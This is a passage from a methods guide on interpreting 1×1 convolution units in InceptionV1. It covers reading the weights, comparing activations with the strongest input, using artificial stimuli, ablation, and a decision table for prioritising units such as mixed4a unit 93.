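The next step is to list the unit's weights together with what each input channel responds to. It is better to rank the inputs by weight times typical activation, because a large weight matters little if its channel is nearly always inactive.

Optimised images can suggest labels for the input channels, but they shouldn't be the final evidence. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined optimised images for the last layer of InceptionV1. Throughout the first two thirds of the network, an optimised image and a photograph of the same class produced activations about as different as those produced by photographs of unrelated classes. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the inputs at which a function is highest and lowest don't reliably predict its other values, even for a linear function of several variables. A 1×1 unit before its ReLU is such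 a function of its channels. If every channel ranges from 0 to 1, the input that maximises the unit sets channels with positive weights to 1 and those with negative weights to 0. This input is the same whether a positive weight is 3 or 0.1, which is a good reason to read the weights themselves.

Suppose the list shows weights of 1 on four rectified channels for vertical edges and stripes, with phases a quarter of a cycle apart, a weight of −1 on a channel for horizontal stripes, and weights near zero on the rest. These weights suggest that the unit behaves like a complex Gabor unit, but that is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

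The third step is to record the activations of the unit and its strongest input on many photographs and see how closely they agree. The photographs should cover the whole range of activation, as Gorton's did by sampling from ten equal intervals between zero and the maximum. Showing only images above a cut-off is risky. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that many of these images will barely pass the cut-off, and that a slightly different one can make the feature appear to mean something else. If the unit is close to a scaled copy of one input, the study can turn to that input instead.

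The next step is to test what the unit adds, using artificial stimuli. The four vertical channels in the example have equal weights, so any of them can count as the strongest input. At a contrast that gives a peak response of 4, the results would be as follows.

| Stimulus | Strongest input | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge, bright on the right | 4 | 4 |
| The same edge with contrast reversed | 0 | 4 |
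| Vertical stripes, best position for the input | 4 | 4 |
| Stripes shifted by an eighth of a cycle | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle | 0 | 4 |
| Horizontal stripes | 0 | 0 |

The input stops responding when the edge is reversed or the stripes move, but the unit keeps responding. A unit that only copied the input would have the same values in both columns. The single edge is needed because stripes alone can't separate the effects of contrast and position.

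The last step is to ablate the unit by fixing its output at its average value and measuring how later units and the network's accuracy change. The average is safer than an extreme value, which could push later layers outside the range in which their features keep their meaning. A second version replaces the unit's output with a rescaled copy of its strongest input. If later units respond as before, they don't depend on whatever the 1×1 weights added.

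| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| One input accounts for nearly all of the response | Read through the unit to that input |
| The unit merges or rejects patterns in a way no single input does, and later units depend on this | Study it in depth |
| Unrelated patterns arrive through separate inputs | Split the unit, or look for directions across the layer |
| A reducing unit has no clear meaning, but expanded weights predict the next layer well | Read through it |
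| Expanded weights predict the next layer badly | Study the reducing units and the spatial filter together |
| The response is clear, but ablation changes almost nothing | Give it low priority, unless removing similar units together has an effect |

Unit 93 of mixed4a, the high-low frequency detector that appears to be in a 1×1 branch, would be a good unit to study first. If one channel of mixed3b already has the same response, unit 93 only relays it, and the mixed3b channel is the one to study. If unit 93 combines several channels with different preferences, and responds to the boundary between textures more consistently than any of them, it is worth studying as closely as the curve detectors were.
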